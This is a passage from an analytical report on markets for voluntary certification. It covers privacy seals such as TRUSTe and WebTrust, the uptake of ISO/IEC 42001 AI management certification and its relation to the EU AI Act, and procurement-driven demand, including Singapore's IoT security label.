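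There is also evidence that some buyers never learn which seals are real or what they guarantee. Connolly describes a 2003 study that showed consumers three real seals and a fake one, Web Shield, that the researchers had made from clip art. TRUSTe's seal was familiar to 42% of them, BBBOnLine's to 29%, the fake to 15% and WebTrust's to 8%. In the accountants' own research in 2000, 22% of participants wrongly believed that WebTrust gave customers absolute protection against fraud.

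Imitators sold cheaper privacy seals. One company charged $15.99 a year, and another included a seal in a $49 kit with no checks at all. Connolly found 22 sites that claimed to be registered with a scheme called PrivacyBot, but could confirm only three as active members. Few of the people reassured by TRUSTe's seal are likely to have read its terms and conditions, which forbade users to rely on its certifications.

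### The FTC's case against TRUSTe

In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe, which had promised to recheck every member each year. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of these checks between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had publicly defended its process as rigorous in 2006. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe let members keep describing it as a non-profit after 2008.

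TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The FTC (2015) voted 5–0 to finalize the order, which barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and required it to keep detailed records of its work on children's privacy for ten years.

The settlement payment was less than $200 for each missed check, while the cheapest TRUSTe membership in 2008 cost $500 a year. TRUSTe's seals had brought in $4.4 million, according to a later TRUSTe fact sheet (2007). The payment was therefore a weak deterrent, although the order exposed the company to penalties of up to $16,000 for each future violation.

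The FTC acted because TRUSTe had broken a specific promise about its own work. It did not have to show that any certified site was unsafe, which would have been much harder. A certifier that promised less would have been safer from this kind of case, so deception law may encourage certifiers to make vaguer claims as well as to check sites more carefully.

TRUSTe later renamed itself TrustArc. In a company description reproduced by the IT History Society, it says the new name reflects its change from a certification company into a provider of privacy compliance software and services. It still sells certificates under the TRUSTe name.

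### WebTrust finds a different buyer

The AICPA's president predicted that more than 400 sites would carry the WebTrust seal within a year of its launch, and the institute said it had trained over 1,500 accountants to do the work. Accounting Today's *Sons of WebTrust?* reported 41 sites after six years. The number later fell to 16, according to Accounting Today's *WebTrust*.

According to Accounting Today's *Remembering WebTrust*, online shoppers had little need for the certificate because most paid by credit card, and the card companies generally limited their losses to $50. Shoppers also didn't think of accountants as experts on websites. The AICPA eventually handed the programme to its Canadian counterpart and displayed another company's security seal on its own site.

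WebTrust did succeed in its version for certification authorities, the companies that issue the digital certificates browsers use to confirm they have reached a genuine website. By 2001 Microsoft required these companies to have the kind of assurance WebTrust offered. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires them to pass a full audit at least once a year, using either WebTrust's criteria or, at Google's discretion, a European alternative. If Chrome stops trusting an authority, people who visit its customers' websites can see a warning or an error page, so no business would want to use that authority's certificates on its website.

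In this case a few browser makers decide for everyone who uses their software, so shoppers don't need to recognise a seal or know that WebTrust exists. The browser makers also have the expertise to question an audit. According to CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026), Apple plans to require certificate authorities to supply a detailed account of the auditors' tests within 30 days of a request. The browser makers also wanted auditors to disclose how they choose samples, but put the rule aside when an auditor objected that it was too complicated.

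### Certificates with a legal use

The privacy certificates that survive mostly help companies comply with a law. The oldest example comes from the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. Under its safe harbour provision, the FTC can approve a private programme whose rules protect children at least as well as its own, and a company that follows those rules counts as complying with the FTC's. kidSAFE, one of the approved programmes, tells customers that its certification helps shield them from FTC fines.

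The benefit did not create a large market. TRUSTe had only 30 children's seals in 2006 and 19 in 2007. According to Connolly, two specialist programmes, run by the games-rating body ESRB and the company PRIVO, had about 50 members each in 2008. PRIVO now says it certifies hundreds of apps, sites and games, though one member may have many of these. Companies can also comply with the law without joining a programme, which presumably keeps membership low.

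Privacy seal programmes that give companies a legal benefit have lasted. ESRB's turned 25 in April 2026 (ESRB, 2026), while BBBOnLine's privacy seal, which had far more members, closed after nine years. A games company in ESRB's programme gets the legal benefit even if no parent ever notices the seal.

The FTC also supervises these programmes, whereas nobody supervised the general privacy seals. Each programme must assess its members every year, discipline any that break the rules, and report to the FTC, which can withdraw its approval. BBB National Programs' *Foghorn Whistle Blows* explains that recent amendments also require programmes to give the FTC copies of consumer complaints about violations. Edelman suggested something similar for web seals in 2009. The FTC (2025) also requires each programme to publish a list of the companies and services it has certified and update it every six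 months, which should make them easier for outsiders to count.

A second group of certificates concerns personal data that companies send abroad. Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a group of economies around the Pacific, developed cross-border privacy rules, and approved certifiers checked companies against them. TRUSTe said in 2008 that it would be the American certifier in the pilot project.

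A global version with the same requirements opened in June 2025. The Global CBPR Forum's *Global Forum Assembly (GFA) Chair Annual Report* (2026) reports about 100 certified companies at the launch, covering over 2,000 entities. It also reports 30% growth in nine months, which would make about 130 companies. That is few for a scheme open to businesses in several of the world's largest economies. Japan, Singapore, Bermuda and Dubai's financial centre accept the certificate as a legal basis for transferring data, which should make it more useful. The requirements become stricter in April 2027, and renewals after that will show whether companies value the legal recognition enough to do the extra work.

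The EU chose a weaker incentive in Article 42 of its General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, which provides for voluntary certificates that companies can use as evidence of compliance. According to Clym, EU regulators didn't approve the first Europe-wide seal, Europrivacy, until October 2022, and at first only organisations in the EU and a few neighbouring countries could apply. There appears to be no published total of holders.

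Certification does not limit regulators' powers, so a company with the Europrivacy seal can still be investigated and fined (National Technology News, *EU expands GDPR certification to support global data transfers*). A children's privacy certificate gives an American games company more legal protection than Europrivacy gives a European retailer.

In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, approved updated criteria for the seal (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *EDPB Approves First European Data Protection Seals for GDPR Compliance*). It also approved a version that companies outside Europe can use to help justify receiving personal data from Europe, provided they make binding commitments. This version gives applicants a more definite reason to pay, but many already have contracts that serve the same purpose.

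## ISO/IEC 42001: what it certifies and who has taken it up

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to govern its AI. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published it in December 2023, and private certifiers decide whether a company meets it. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, by contrast, wrote their own rules and judged their own applicants.

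The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should have less trouble finding demand than any other AI certificate on sale. Purchasing managers already know ISO's name, and large certifiers such as BSI, SGS and TÜV SÜD can offer the certificate to clients who buy their other ones. Unfamiliarity would therefore be a poor explanation if few companies took it up.

### What a company has to do

According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to decide who is responsible for its AI, judge the risks, record its decisions, check how its systems perform and deal with problems as they arise. These requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same outline as ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security.

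Larkfield would start by working out who has a stake in its ranking tool and which laws apply to it (clause 4). Its senior managers would adopt an AI policy and decide who is responsible for what (clause 5). Larkfield would then assess the risks and plan how to deal with them (clause 6), train staff and keep records (clause 7), and carry out the plan (clause 8). After that it would have to monitor the results, audit itself and report to senior managers (clause 9), then correct whatever went wrong (clause 10).

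Clause 6 also requires an assessment of an AI system's impact on individuals, groups and society. Larkfield would therefore have to consider the candidates its tool rejects, who have no say in the hospital's purchase. This is an advantage over a label designed only around what buyers want, but Larkfield carries out the assessment itself and decides what to do about the results.

Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, which are specific measures for managing AI risks. They cover nine areas, including data, the development of AI systems, information for users, and dealings with suppliers. For example, a company should record where its data came from, define how it will test a system, and give staff a way to raise concerns.

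Companies don't have to adopt every control. Each company writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and gives reasons for leaving out the rest. A law firm that only uses other companies' AI could reasonably omit most of the controls on development. Larkfield would struggle to justify omitting those on data quality. The hospital should ask for this statement, because two companies with the same certificate may have adopted quite different controls.

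### Scope and the audit

Larkfield also decides which part of its business the certificate covers. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, announced in November 2024 that it was the first major cloud provider with the certificate, and named four services it covered: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. AWS sold many other AI services at the time, and customers could not assume that the auditors had looked at those.

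A buyer can learn only a limited amount from the certificate published by Auditdata (2026), a Danish company. Its scope is the use of AI to support software development, operation and product improvement, as well as in consulting and internal processes. The certificate refers to version 2 of Auditdata's statement of applicability but doesn't list the controls. A customer who wants to know whether the scope includes an AI feature in a particular product would have to ask.

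The certifier audits in two stages. Auditors first read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready. They then interview staff and sample records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. The company must correct any serious failure before it can get the certificate, but the auditors can accept a plan for correcting a minor one. Certificates typically last three years, with a surveillance audit each year, according to AI CERTs, which sells AI training. Auditdata's auditors finished their site visit on 2 April 2026, the certifier made its decision a week later, and the first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027.

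Reliable price information is scarce. Certifiers usually quote each applicant separately, based on the audit days needed, and many of the figures online come from firms that sell help with preparation. For a company starting from nothing, staff time probably costs more than the certifier's fee.

Companies that already hold ISO/IEC 27001 pay the least for the AI certificate, because they already run internal audits and management reviews, and one visit can cover both standards. Isle of Man Today's *Isle of Man firm secures ISO certification for AI governance* (2026) describes a local technology group, Dynascale, that earned both certificates after a single combined audit. If an existing ISO/IEC 27001 certificate halved Larkfield's cost from $150,000 to $75,000 a year, the share of buyers who must ask for the AI certificate before it pays for itself would fall from 7.5% to 3.75%.

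### What the auditors do not test

Suppose Larkfield discovers that its tool shortlists older candidates at 70% of the rate for younger ones. Larkfield records the result, and its managers decide the risk is acceptable and write down their reasons. The auditors can ask whether Larkfield followed its own risk criteria and considered the law. The standard sets no minimum fairness score or accuracy, so they can't fail Larkfield for missing one. They also don't run the tool on test CVs.

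A company that had never considered age bias would probably do worse in the audit than one that had measured the bias and tolerated it. That makes sense for a management standard, since a company that measures a problem is better placed to fix it. But the hospital wants to know how large the bias is, and the certificate doesn't show that.

The standard also leaves technical security controls to ISO/IEC 27001, according to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*, an anonymous guide. A buyer worried about both AI governance and data theft therefore needs to look for two certificates.

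Auditdata's certificate includes a warning that it "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services". Auditdata can say that its management system is certified, but it can't put the mark on its software as if somebody had tested it. The rules for management-system certifiers forbid uses of their marks that imply a product has passed testing.

Certifiers' marketing is less restrained. In *Artificial Intelligence Management*, the Spanish certifier AENOR shows a seal for the certificate, promises "peace of mind in the management and use of artificial intelligence systems" and mentions "protecting against improper use". A company may legitimately display such a seal on its website, a click away from the product, and a buyer could easily mistake it for a product certificate.

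### How many companies hold it

The best source on uptake is the ISO Survey, a yearly count of valid certificates for management-system standards. The 2025 edition, which counts certificates valid on 31 December 2025, is the first to include ISO/IEC 42001. *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), an announcement by the international accreditation authority Global ACI, highlights the totals for the three largest standards, led by ISO 9001 with 1,611,729 certificates. It mentions the addition of ISO/IEC 42001 but gives no certificate count for it.

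The more widely cited figure is much less reliable. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry compilations that put the total at about 350 organisations in mid-2026. It also says that ISO keeps no official count, but the new survey has made that claim out of date. Compilers of such lists can easily miss companies that don't publicise their certificates. If they relied on announcements in English, they may have missed most certificates in China, which had 44% of the world's ISO 9001 certificates in 2024. The true total could be in the thousands.

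Companies' claims to be among the first certified are consistent with a low number of certificates, at least outside China. Dynascale is believed to be the first holder on the Isle of Man. Airship (2026), which sells customer-messaging software, described itself in October 2026 as one of the first in the "customer experience industry". These claims are weak evidence, though, because any company can be among the first if it defines its industry narrowly enough.

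Whatever the exact total, it is small compared with the number of companies that could apply. ISO/IEC 42001 is for organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. The Estonian standards body EVS notes in its *ISO/IEC 42001* that 20% of enterprises in the European Union used AI in 2025, which probably means several hundred thousand potential applicants in Europe alone.

### The comparison with older standards

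GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 (quality management) and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001 (information security). If the estimate of 350 were right, there would be roughly one ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for every 4,200 ISO 9001 certificates and every 276 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. But the older standards have spread over decades, partly because large customers came to require them, so a fairer comparison is with ISO/IEC 27001 at the same age.

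ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 27001 in October 2005. ISO counted 5,797 certificates at the end of 2006 and 7,732 at the end of 2007 (ISO, 2008), then 9,246 at the end of 2008 (ISO, 2009). The standard therefore had roughly 8,000 certificates thirty months after publication, more than 20 times the estimate for ISO/IEC 42001 at the same age in mid-2026.

This ratio may be misleading. According to Pentestro's *ISO 27001 Certification Statistics*, ISO/IEC 27001 grew out of an older British standard, BS 7799. It therefore began with companies that already had most of what they needed for certification. At the end of 2007, Japan alone held 4,896 of the 7,732 certificates. The United States had 94 then and 4,260 by 2024, so a slow start in a large market did not prevent later growth.

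The two numbers also come from different kinds of count. Pentestro, a blog, cites a separate tally of 4,500 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 in April 2008, well below ISO's figure for four months earlier. If the ISO/IEC 42001 estimate is too low by the same proportion, the real total would be about 600. Even if it includes only one holder in five, the total would be 1,750, still less than a quarter of what ISO/IEC 27001 had at that age. The AI standard seems to have started more slowly, but the estimate of 350 is too uncertain to support a precise ratio.

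### Why the survey's growth rates mislead

Future editions of the ISO Survey will let people calculate how fast uptake of ISO/IEC 42001 is growing, but recent results for the older standards show that such calculations can be badly wrong. The 2022 figures below come from a copy of ISO's results.

| End of year | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 27001 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,265,216 | 71,549 |
| 2023 | 837,978 | 47,291 |
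| 2024 | 1,474,118 | 96,709 |

ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 27001 apparently each lost 34% of their certificates in 2023, then grew by 76% and 104% respectively in 2024. It is hard to believe that a third of certified companies dropped certification in one year and that even more gained it the next.

A change in who reported is a much better explanation. Certifiers used to take part voluntarily, and ISO warned in its notes to the 2020 survey that changes in participation could affect the results. The 2024 figures come from CertSearch, a global database of certificates. IAF, the accreditation forum that Global ACI has since replaced, required certifiers to upload their certificates there (IAF, 2025). The number of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates grew by 35% from 2022 to 2024, which is fast but believable, and some of that growth is due to better reporting.

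ISO/IEC 42001 entered the survey after this change, so its figures should be more consistent. However, the survey counts only certificates from accredited certifiers, and some certifiers were still waiting for accreditation at the end of 2025. Once they gain accreditation, certificates for clients they have already audited could appear in the next count as growth.

### Approving the certifiers

For the standard's first year and a half, certifiers of AI management systems had only the general rules in ISO/IEC 17021 to follow. Under those rules, an auditor who knew information security but little about AI might judge Larkfield's impact assessment thorough only because they had never seen a good one.

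In July 2025, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers and the bodies that accredit them. ISO (2025) describes it as adding requirements for competence and rigour in auditing AI to the general rules for certifiers. Its contents include audit time, surveillance, renewal and the withdrawal of certificates (iTeh Standards, 2025). The rules on audit time may matter most commercially, because they limit how far a certifier can undercut its rivals by sending fewer people for fewer days.

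Some certificates are older than these rules. AWS described its November 2024 certificate as accredited, so at least one accreditation body must have approved a certifier by then. CEPA reported that UKAS, the UK accreditation body, had accredited BSI by January 2026. According to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA*, BSI was the first certifier with approval from both UKAS and its Dutch counterpart. ANAB, an American accreditation body, approved BSI in March (BSI, 2026). It has also approved DQS, a German certifier.

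A careful buyer had good reason to wait until 2026, so a low count up to then partly reflects a shortage of approved certifiers. That explanation is getting weaker as more certifiers seek approval. BSI says the AI certification landscape is "becoming crowded", and at UKAS alone, 19 certifiers were applying or close to approval in September 2025. If only 350 organisations in the world were certified, dividing them among those 19 would give each about 18 clients and leave none for any other certifier.

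Certifiers can survive a small market because ISO/IEC 42001 certification is an extra service for most of them, and they may expect demand to grow. But a certifier with few AI clients has more to lose if it fails one in an audit. ISO/IEC 42006 limits how short an audit can be, but the applicant still chooses and pays the auditor.

### Who gets certified

Publicly known certificate holders include the cloud provider AWS. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* also names IBM's Granite models, the automation company UiPath, Singapore's Changi Airport and Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. The handbook calls Anthropic's January 2025 certificate the first, although AWS had announced its own two months earlier.

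Consultancies have also applied for certification. KPMG (2025) announced that its international entity had the certificate, following member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States. KPMG also publishes a guide to getting certified, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026), and its own certificate helps it sell that advice. This gives KPMG a sensible business reason to be certified even if no AI buyer asks for the certificate.

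Many of the smaller holders already had other certificates:

| Company | Business | Other certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Vocalbeats.AI | AI apps | ISO/IEC 27001 and 27701 (privacy) |
| AI Clearing | Infrastructure analytics | ISO 9001, ISO 45001 (workplace safety), ISO/IEC 27001 and 5259-3 (data quality) |
| IQ-EQ | Investor services | ISO/IEC 27001 and 20000 (IT services) |
| IAS | Advertising measurement | Two other AI certificates |

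The details come from The Datatech Times' *Vocalbeats.AI wins ISO/IEC 42001 certification for AI governance* (2026), SGS (2025), IQ-EQ (2025) and MarTech Series. AI Clearing was SGS's first client for ISO/IEC 42001. Besides ISO/IEC 42001, IAS holds other AI certificates, including one from TrustArc, formerly TRUSTe. According to MarTech Series, no other company in the world has the same combination, but advertising that makes little sense if the aim is to have a certificate that buyers recognise.

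These companies are not a representative sample. A company that announces one certificate may tend to collect and announce others, while one that got certified because its largest customer insisted might never announce it.

### Reasons given and evidence of demand

In press releases, companies mostly explain their certification in terms of leadership and commitment. KPMG refers to its "global leadership in responsible, ethical, and trustworthy AI", and IQ-EQ to innovation and transparency. BSI encourages this framing by telling companies with ISO/IEC 27001 that the AI certificate "signals leadership, not just compliance". Airship gives a more commercial reason: its certificate helps customers streamline procurement. This could mean that purchasing managers ask Airship fewer questions, which would be valuable, but the claim would be more convincing if Airship named a customer that had shortened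 its questionnaire.

Most direct claims about customer demand come from companies that benefit from it. In March 2026, BSI wrote of "rapidly growing global demand". AI CERTs reports that cloud customers now ask vendors for proof of compliance, and cites Deloitte analysts as saying that standing out from competitors is the biggest motive for certification. Neither company counts tenders or lost sales.

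If the Deloitte analysts are right that companies seek certification to stand out, uptake may slow as certification spreads, because a certificate is less of an advantage once competitors have it too. When customers require a certificate, the incentive to get one grows as it spreads, because vendors without it lose more business. Larkfield might therefore be enthusiastic about being the first certified recruitment vendor but have little interest in being the fortieth, unless hospitals had started to require certification.

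Clean audit results don't settle the question either. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings, and Dynascale's auditors raised no non-conformances, but both companies may simply have prepared well. The number of applicants each certifier turns away would be more useful, but certifiers don't usually announce it.

### What the certificate is worth under the EU AI Act

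Sellers of certification often mention the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* says the certificate can help organisations demonstrate "a structured and credible approach". This careful wording doesn't say that a certified company complies with the law.

Under the Act, authorities presume that an AI system which meets a harmonised standard also meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity. A standard counts as harmonised for this purpose only if it comes from a European standards body at the Commission's request and the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard written for companies in general, and a certificate to it does not by itself give a presumption of conformity. KPMG (2025) tells clients that the standard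 does not replace laws or regulations.

Part of the difficulty is that the certificate covers a company's management system, while the Act sets requirements for each high-risk AI system, including data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The Act classes software for filtering job applications as high-risk, so Larkfield could have an excellent management system and still sell a tool that fails one of these requirements.

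The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. This requirement overlaps much more with ISO/IEC 42001, but Europe is writing its own standard for it too. The responsible committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, has over 300 experts from more than 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The committee released a draft quality management standard, prEN 18286, in November 2025, according to Nemko Digital. Once the Commission has published a reference to the final version, following it could give Larkfield a presumption of conformity for its quality management system, but not for the accuracy of its tool.

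The Act may not require Larkfield to hire a certifier, because providers of recruitment tools generally carry out their own conformity assessment and declare that the system complies. Following ISO/IEC 42001 can help Larkfield organise this work, even if it doesn't pay for certification. The certificate brings no safe harbour, unlike membership of an American children's privacy programme.

The European standard may make some companies delay ISO/IEC 42001 certification. If Larkfield expects its European customers to ask about prEN 18286 in a year or two, it could save its money until then. Or it could get certified now and reuse most of the paperwork, as its certifier would presumably recommend.

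### A slow start or an extra badge

These early results have two plausible explanations. The hopeful one is that ISO/IEC 42001 is spreading the way ISO/IEC 27001 did. Companies with existing management systems get certified first because it costs them least, customers gradually learn to ask for the certificate, and other vendors follow. The sceptical one is that the certificate mainly appeals to companies that already have several and can add another cheaply, while buyers behave as they did before.

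The overlap with other certificates fits both accounts, and so would rapid growth. If holders added the AI standard to a tenth of the ISO/IEC 27001 certificates counted in 2024, there would be more than 9,600 new certificates, even if no customer had asked for one. The sceptical account has slightly more support for now, because many companies are known to have added the certificate to others they already held, and there are hardly any documented cases of a buyer rejecting a vendor for lacking it. But such rejections are much less likely to become public.

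If customers are driving demand, the share of new ISO/IEC 42001 holders with no other ISO certificate should rise, because vendors would be applying for a certificate they need in particular. The IAF CertSearch database already contains the certificates needed to calculate this share, along with daily certification figures, and IAF CertSearch (2025) announced access to survey data going back to 1993. A jump in applications soon after a large buyer changed its contract terms would point to customer demand, while a jump just after several certifiers gained accreditation would suggest that a shortage of accredited certifiers had been limiting uptake.

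CertSearch might also hold evidence of whether buyers rely on certificates. In 2025, IAF launched a service that lets companies connect the database to their procurement software and check suppliers' certificates automatically. If buyers often look up vendors' AI certificates, they are at least paying some attention to them. The scope of certificates could also be evidence, since a customer that depends on a certificate should insist that it cover the service it is buying, and vendors with narrow scopes would then have to widen them.

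Renewals will also test demand. AWS's three-year certificate, issued in November 2024, expires in November 2027. Its renewal would be weak evidence of demand, because the cost is trivial for a company of that size. A start-up with 20 bids a year would be much less likely to pay again unless its customers had asked for the certificate.

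## How contracts, procurement and law create demand

Vendors take a certificate more seriously when a customer refuses to buy without it. The certificate costs Larkfield $150,000 a year, which pays off only if at least 7.5% of its buyers ask for it. Suppose a national purchasing body runs 16 of the 200 tenders Larkfield enters each year and excludes vendors without the certificate. Larkfield wins a fifth of its bids, so without the certificate it would lose an average of 3.2 sales a year, worth $160,000. That customer alone would justify the expense, and Larkfield could show the certificate to its other customers at no extra cost.

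A large buyer can therefore end the stand-off between vendors and buyers on its own. The certificate is still formally voluntary, because Larkfield is free to skip those 16 tenders.

### Customers that pass their demands down

Carmakers created demand for quality certificates by requiring their suppliers to get them. In 1994 Chrysler, Ford and General Motors published QS-9000, a version of ISO 9001 for their suppliers, and Chrysler and General Motors gave suppliers until 1997 to get certified. The long notice mattered because it gave suppliers time to prepare and certifiers a reason to train auditors. A buyer that demands a certificate immediately may find that no supplier qualifies.

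ISO/IEC 27001 certification spreads partly through supply chains. A certified company has to manage the security risks from its suppliers, and the easiest way to do that is to ask them for certificates too. ISO/IEC 42001 also has controls on suppliers, so it could spread the same way once enough large companies hold it.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite SOC 2, an accountants' report on a software supplier's controls, as their example of a voluntary framework that purchasing made "effectively mandatory". Corporate buyers began requiring independent evidence of security when they chose vendors, and adoption grew through supply chains without a regulator enforcing it. The paper has no figures for this growth, so it is hard to separate the effect of buyers' requirements from the effect of software platforms that made the reports quicker to get.

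A report like this can pay for itself even if it wins no sales. Many large customers send vendors long security questionnaires, and some accept a SOC 2 report in place of most of the answers. If an AI certificate saved Larkfield ten hours on each of 60 questionnaires a year, at $80 an hour, it would save $48,000. The share of buyers who must ask for the certificate for it to cover its cost would then fall from 7.5% to 5.1%. The saving depends on customers actually shortening their questionnaires.

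Payment-card companies have more power over a merchant than any single customer does, because a merchant that can't take cards loses much of its trade. In 2006, American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa set up a council to run a common security standard, PCI DSS. The companies impose the standard on banks, which write it into their contracts with merchants. Under Visa's rules, a merchant with more than six million Visa transactions a year needs a full assessment every year, while most small merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

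The closest AI equivalents to card companies and banks are probably app stores and cloud providers' marketplaces. They could refuse to list Larkfield's tool without a certificate, but they would lose their commission on it. Card companies and banks had a stronger motive to impose requirements because they bear some of the cost of card fraud.

### Governments as customers

The UK launched Cyber Essentials, a certificate for basic protection against hacking, in June 2014. From that October, suppliers needed it to win central government contracts that involved certain sensitive or personal information. The requirement gave those suppliers a good reason to apply, but few other businesses have adopted the scheme. In the government's 2024 survey of cyber security breaches, about 12% of businesses had heard of Cyber Essentials and about 3% said they followed it.

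Government purchasing had a wider effect on green building. Simcoe and Toffel, in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), studied Californian cities that required green design for their new public buildings. Private developers in those cities also became more likely to use LEED, the green-building certificate, and local suppliers invested more in the expertise it requires. An architect who learns the standard on a town hall can apply it to an office block, so the second LEED building in a city should be cheaper than the first. By contrast, a company that earns Cyber Essentials doesn't make certification much cheaper for other local companies.

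A successful label can also make regulation easier. NTIA quotes a comment that LEED gave lawmakers an objective standard to base building rules on. A voluntary label can become part of the law this way, though its owners may then face pressure to keep the standard at a level everyone can meet.

Demand can also stay largely confined to governments. For *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2022) surveyed organisations in late 2021 about the Common Criteria, a security certification for IT products. About 60 respondents from organisations that make such products answered the questions on barriers to certification.

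| Statement about Common Criteria certification | Response |
|---|---|
| It adds no benefit to our products | 61% disagreed |
| It takes too long compared with the product's life cycle | 61% agreed |
| It costs too much for the benefit it brings | 54% agreed |
| It is not a key driver of commercial customers' purchases | 37% strongly agreed |
| Government purchasing policy does too little to encourage it | 28% agreed |

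Most of these vendors thought certification was good for their products, but many doubted that commercial customers would pay for it. Sun and colleagues cite an average cost of $250,000 over the life of a certification. An IT equipment manufacturer told them that it gets certified as "a market access requirement for various government markets". The US government, for example, requires certified products for specific applications.

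The researchers recruited partly through the Common Criteria's own conference and user forum, so the respondents probably knew and liked the scheme better than most vendors do, which makes their doubts about commercial demand more convincing. Another respondent said that people "once cared" about the certification but that current government security policies did little to encourage it. This is only one person's view, but it suggests that demand based on a purchasing rule can fade when the rule loosens.

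Requiring certification can also leave governments with outdated products. One vendor complained that approval covers a specific release, which is "years old by the time certification is obtained". A telecoms equipment company said its cloud products change monthly. AI vendors also update their models often, so a government that required product certificates might end up buying an outdated version.

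### Singapore's label for home routers

Singapore has had both voluntary and compulsory versions of the same label, which allows a rare comparison. Its Cyber Security Agency launched a four-level label for connected household devices in October 2020. To earn Level 1, a device must come without a universal default password, and its maker must provide software updates and a way to report security flaws. Level 4 adds penetration testing, in which an outside laboratory tries to break into the device.

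Few shoppers seemed to be looking for Singapore's cyber-security label. The Straits Times' *3 Singapore smart home hub, Wi-Fi router brands carry new cyber-security label* (2020) reported that most of the consumers interviewed put other qualities first, such as ease of use and reliability. One said cyber security was not his main concern because he owned nothing worth a ransom. The labelled router in the article's price comparison cost $150 and an unlabelled one $149, so price was not much of an obstacle.

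In 2021 Singapore made Level 1 of its label compulsory for home routers, which an agency official described to Cybersecurity Magazine as critical entry points to home networks. The label stayed voluntary for all other products.

| Date | Products or labels | Status |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 4 | Voluntary |
| July 2022 | 176 | Compulsory for routers |
| October 2022 | Over 200 | Compulsory for routers |
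| February 2026 | 870 | Compulsory for routers |

The later figures come from *Security in the Billions* (Mitchell, Rowley and Sherman, 2022), an agency presentation titled *Transforming Mindsets, Harmonising Standards* (Lim, 2022), and *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, 2026).

The voluntary phase lasted only a few months, and some of the dramatic growth would have happened anyway because other things changed at about the same time. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS(IoT) Updates* (2025), the agency opened the label to all types of consumer device in January 2021 and waived application fees until October 2021.

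Comparing types of device is more informative, because the fee waiver applied to all of them. In October 2022 routers, the one category that had to be labelled, made up about 53% of labelled devices, more than all the smart lights, sensors, switches, hubs, appliances and other devices combined. With 200 labels in total, that would leave about 94 on products that didn't need one, so there was also some voluntary demand.

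Most manufacturers also sought only the lowest level. In July 2022, 148 of the 176 labels were for Level 1. Until April 2025, manufacturers could declare for themselves that they met Levels 1 and 2, but an approved laboratory must now review applications for those levels.

Even the lowest level seems to have changed some products. Lim reported that first-time applicants took 60 days on average to get a Level 1 label, compared with two days for experienced ones. The agency said manufacturers needed time to make engineering changes and set up a policy for supporting their products.

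Some manufacturers have since gone further than the rule requires. On the agency's product list, *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*, the ten newest entries in mid-February 2026 were all routers, and nine of them, all made by ASUS, had Level 2. ASUS may have been competing on security, but Germany also recognises Singapore's label from Level 2 upwards, so a Level 2 label is also useful there. The list then had 516 entries, although 870 products had earned a label in total. Labels on the list last three years, so many of the missing products' labels have probably expired.

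In March 2026 Singapore's government announced that it would raise the compulsory level for routers from Level 1 to Level 2 by the end of 2027. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information said that Level 1 was insufficient against more sophisticated attacks, and cited an international operation that found over 2,700 infected devices there, including routers. This figure is poor evidence on whether the label works, because the ministry did not say how many of the devices had one. People also keep routers for years, so many of the infected routers may be older than the rule.

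### The American label that has not reached the shops

The US Cyber Trust Mark is a similar but voluntary label for connected consumer products. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up the framework in March 2024 and later conditionally approved 11 organisations to administer the label, according to an FCC notice (2026). Shoppers still can't buy a labelled product more than two and a half years after the framework was set up.

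Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports that the FCC paused the Cyber Trust Mark programme in June 2025 over the Chinese connections of UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to lead the programme. UL Solutions stepped down that December, and in April 2026 the FCC picked a non-profit, ioXt Alliance, to replace it.

By late November the FCC was still asking for comments on the label's design, renewals and checks on products already on sale (Geller, 2026, *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program*). It has proposed that manufacturers renew their certification every three years, and comments are due by 23 December (*FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products*, 2026). Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge of the rollout, hopes labelled products will reach shoppers within a year (DiMolfetta,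 2026, *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year*).

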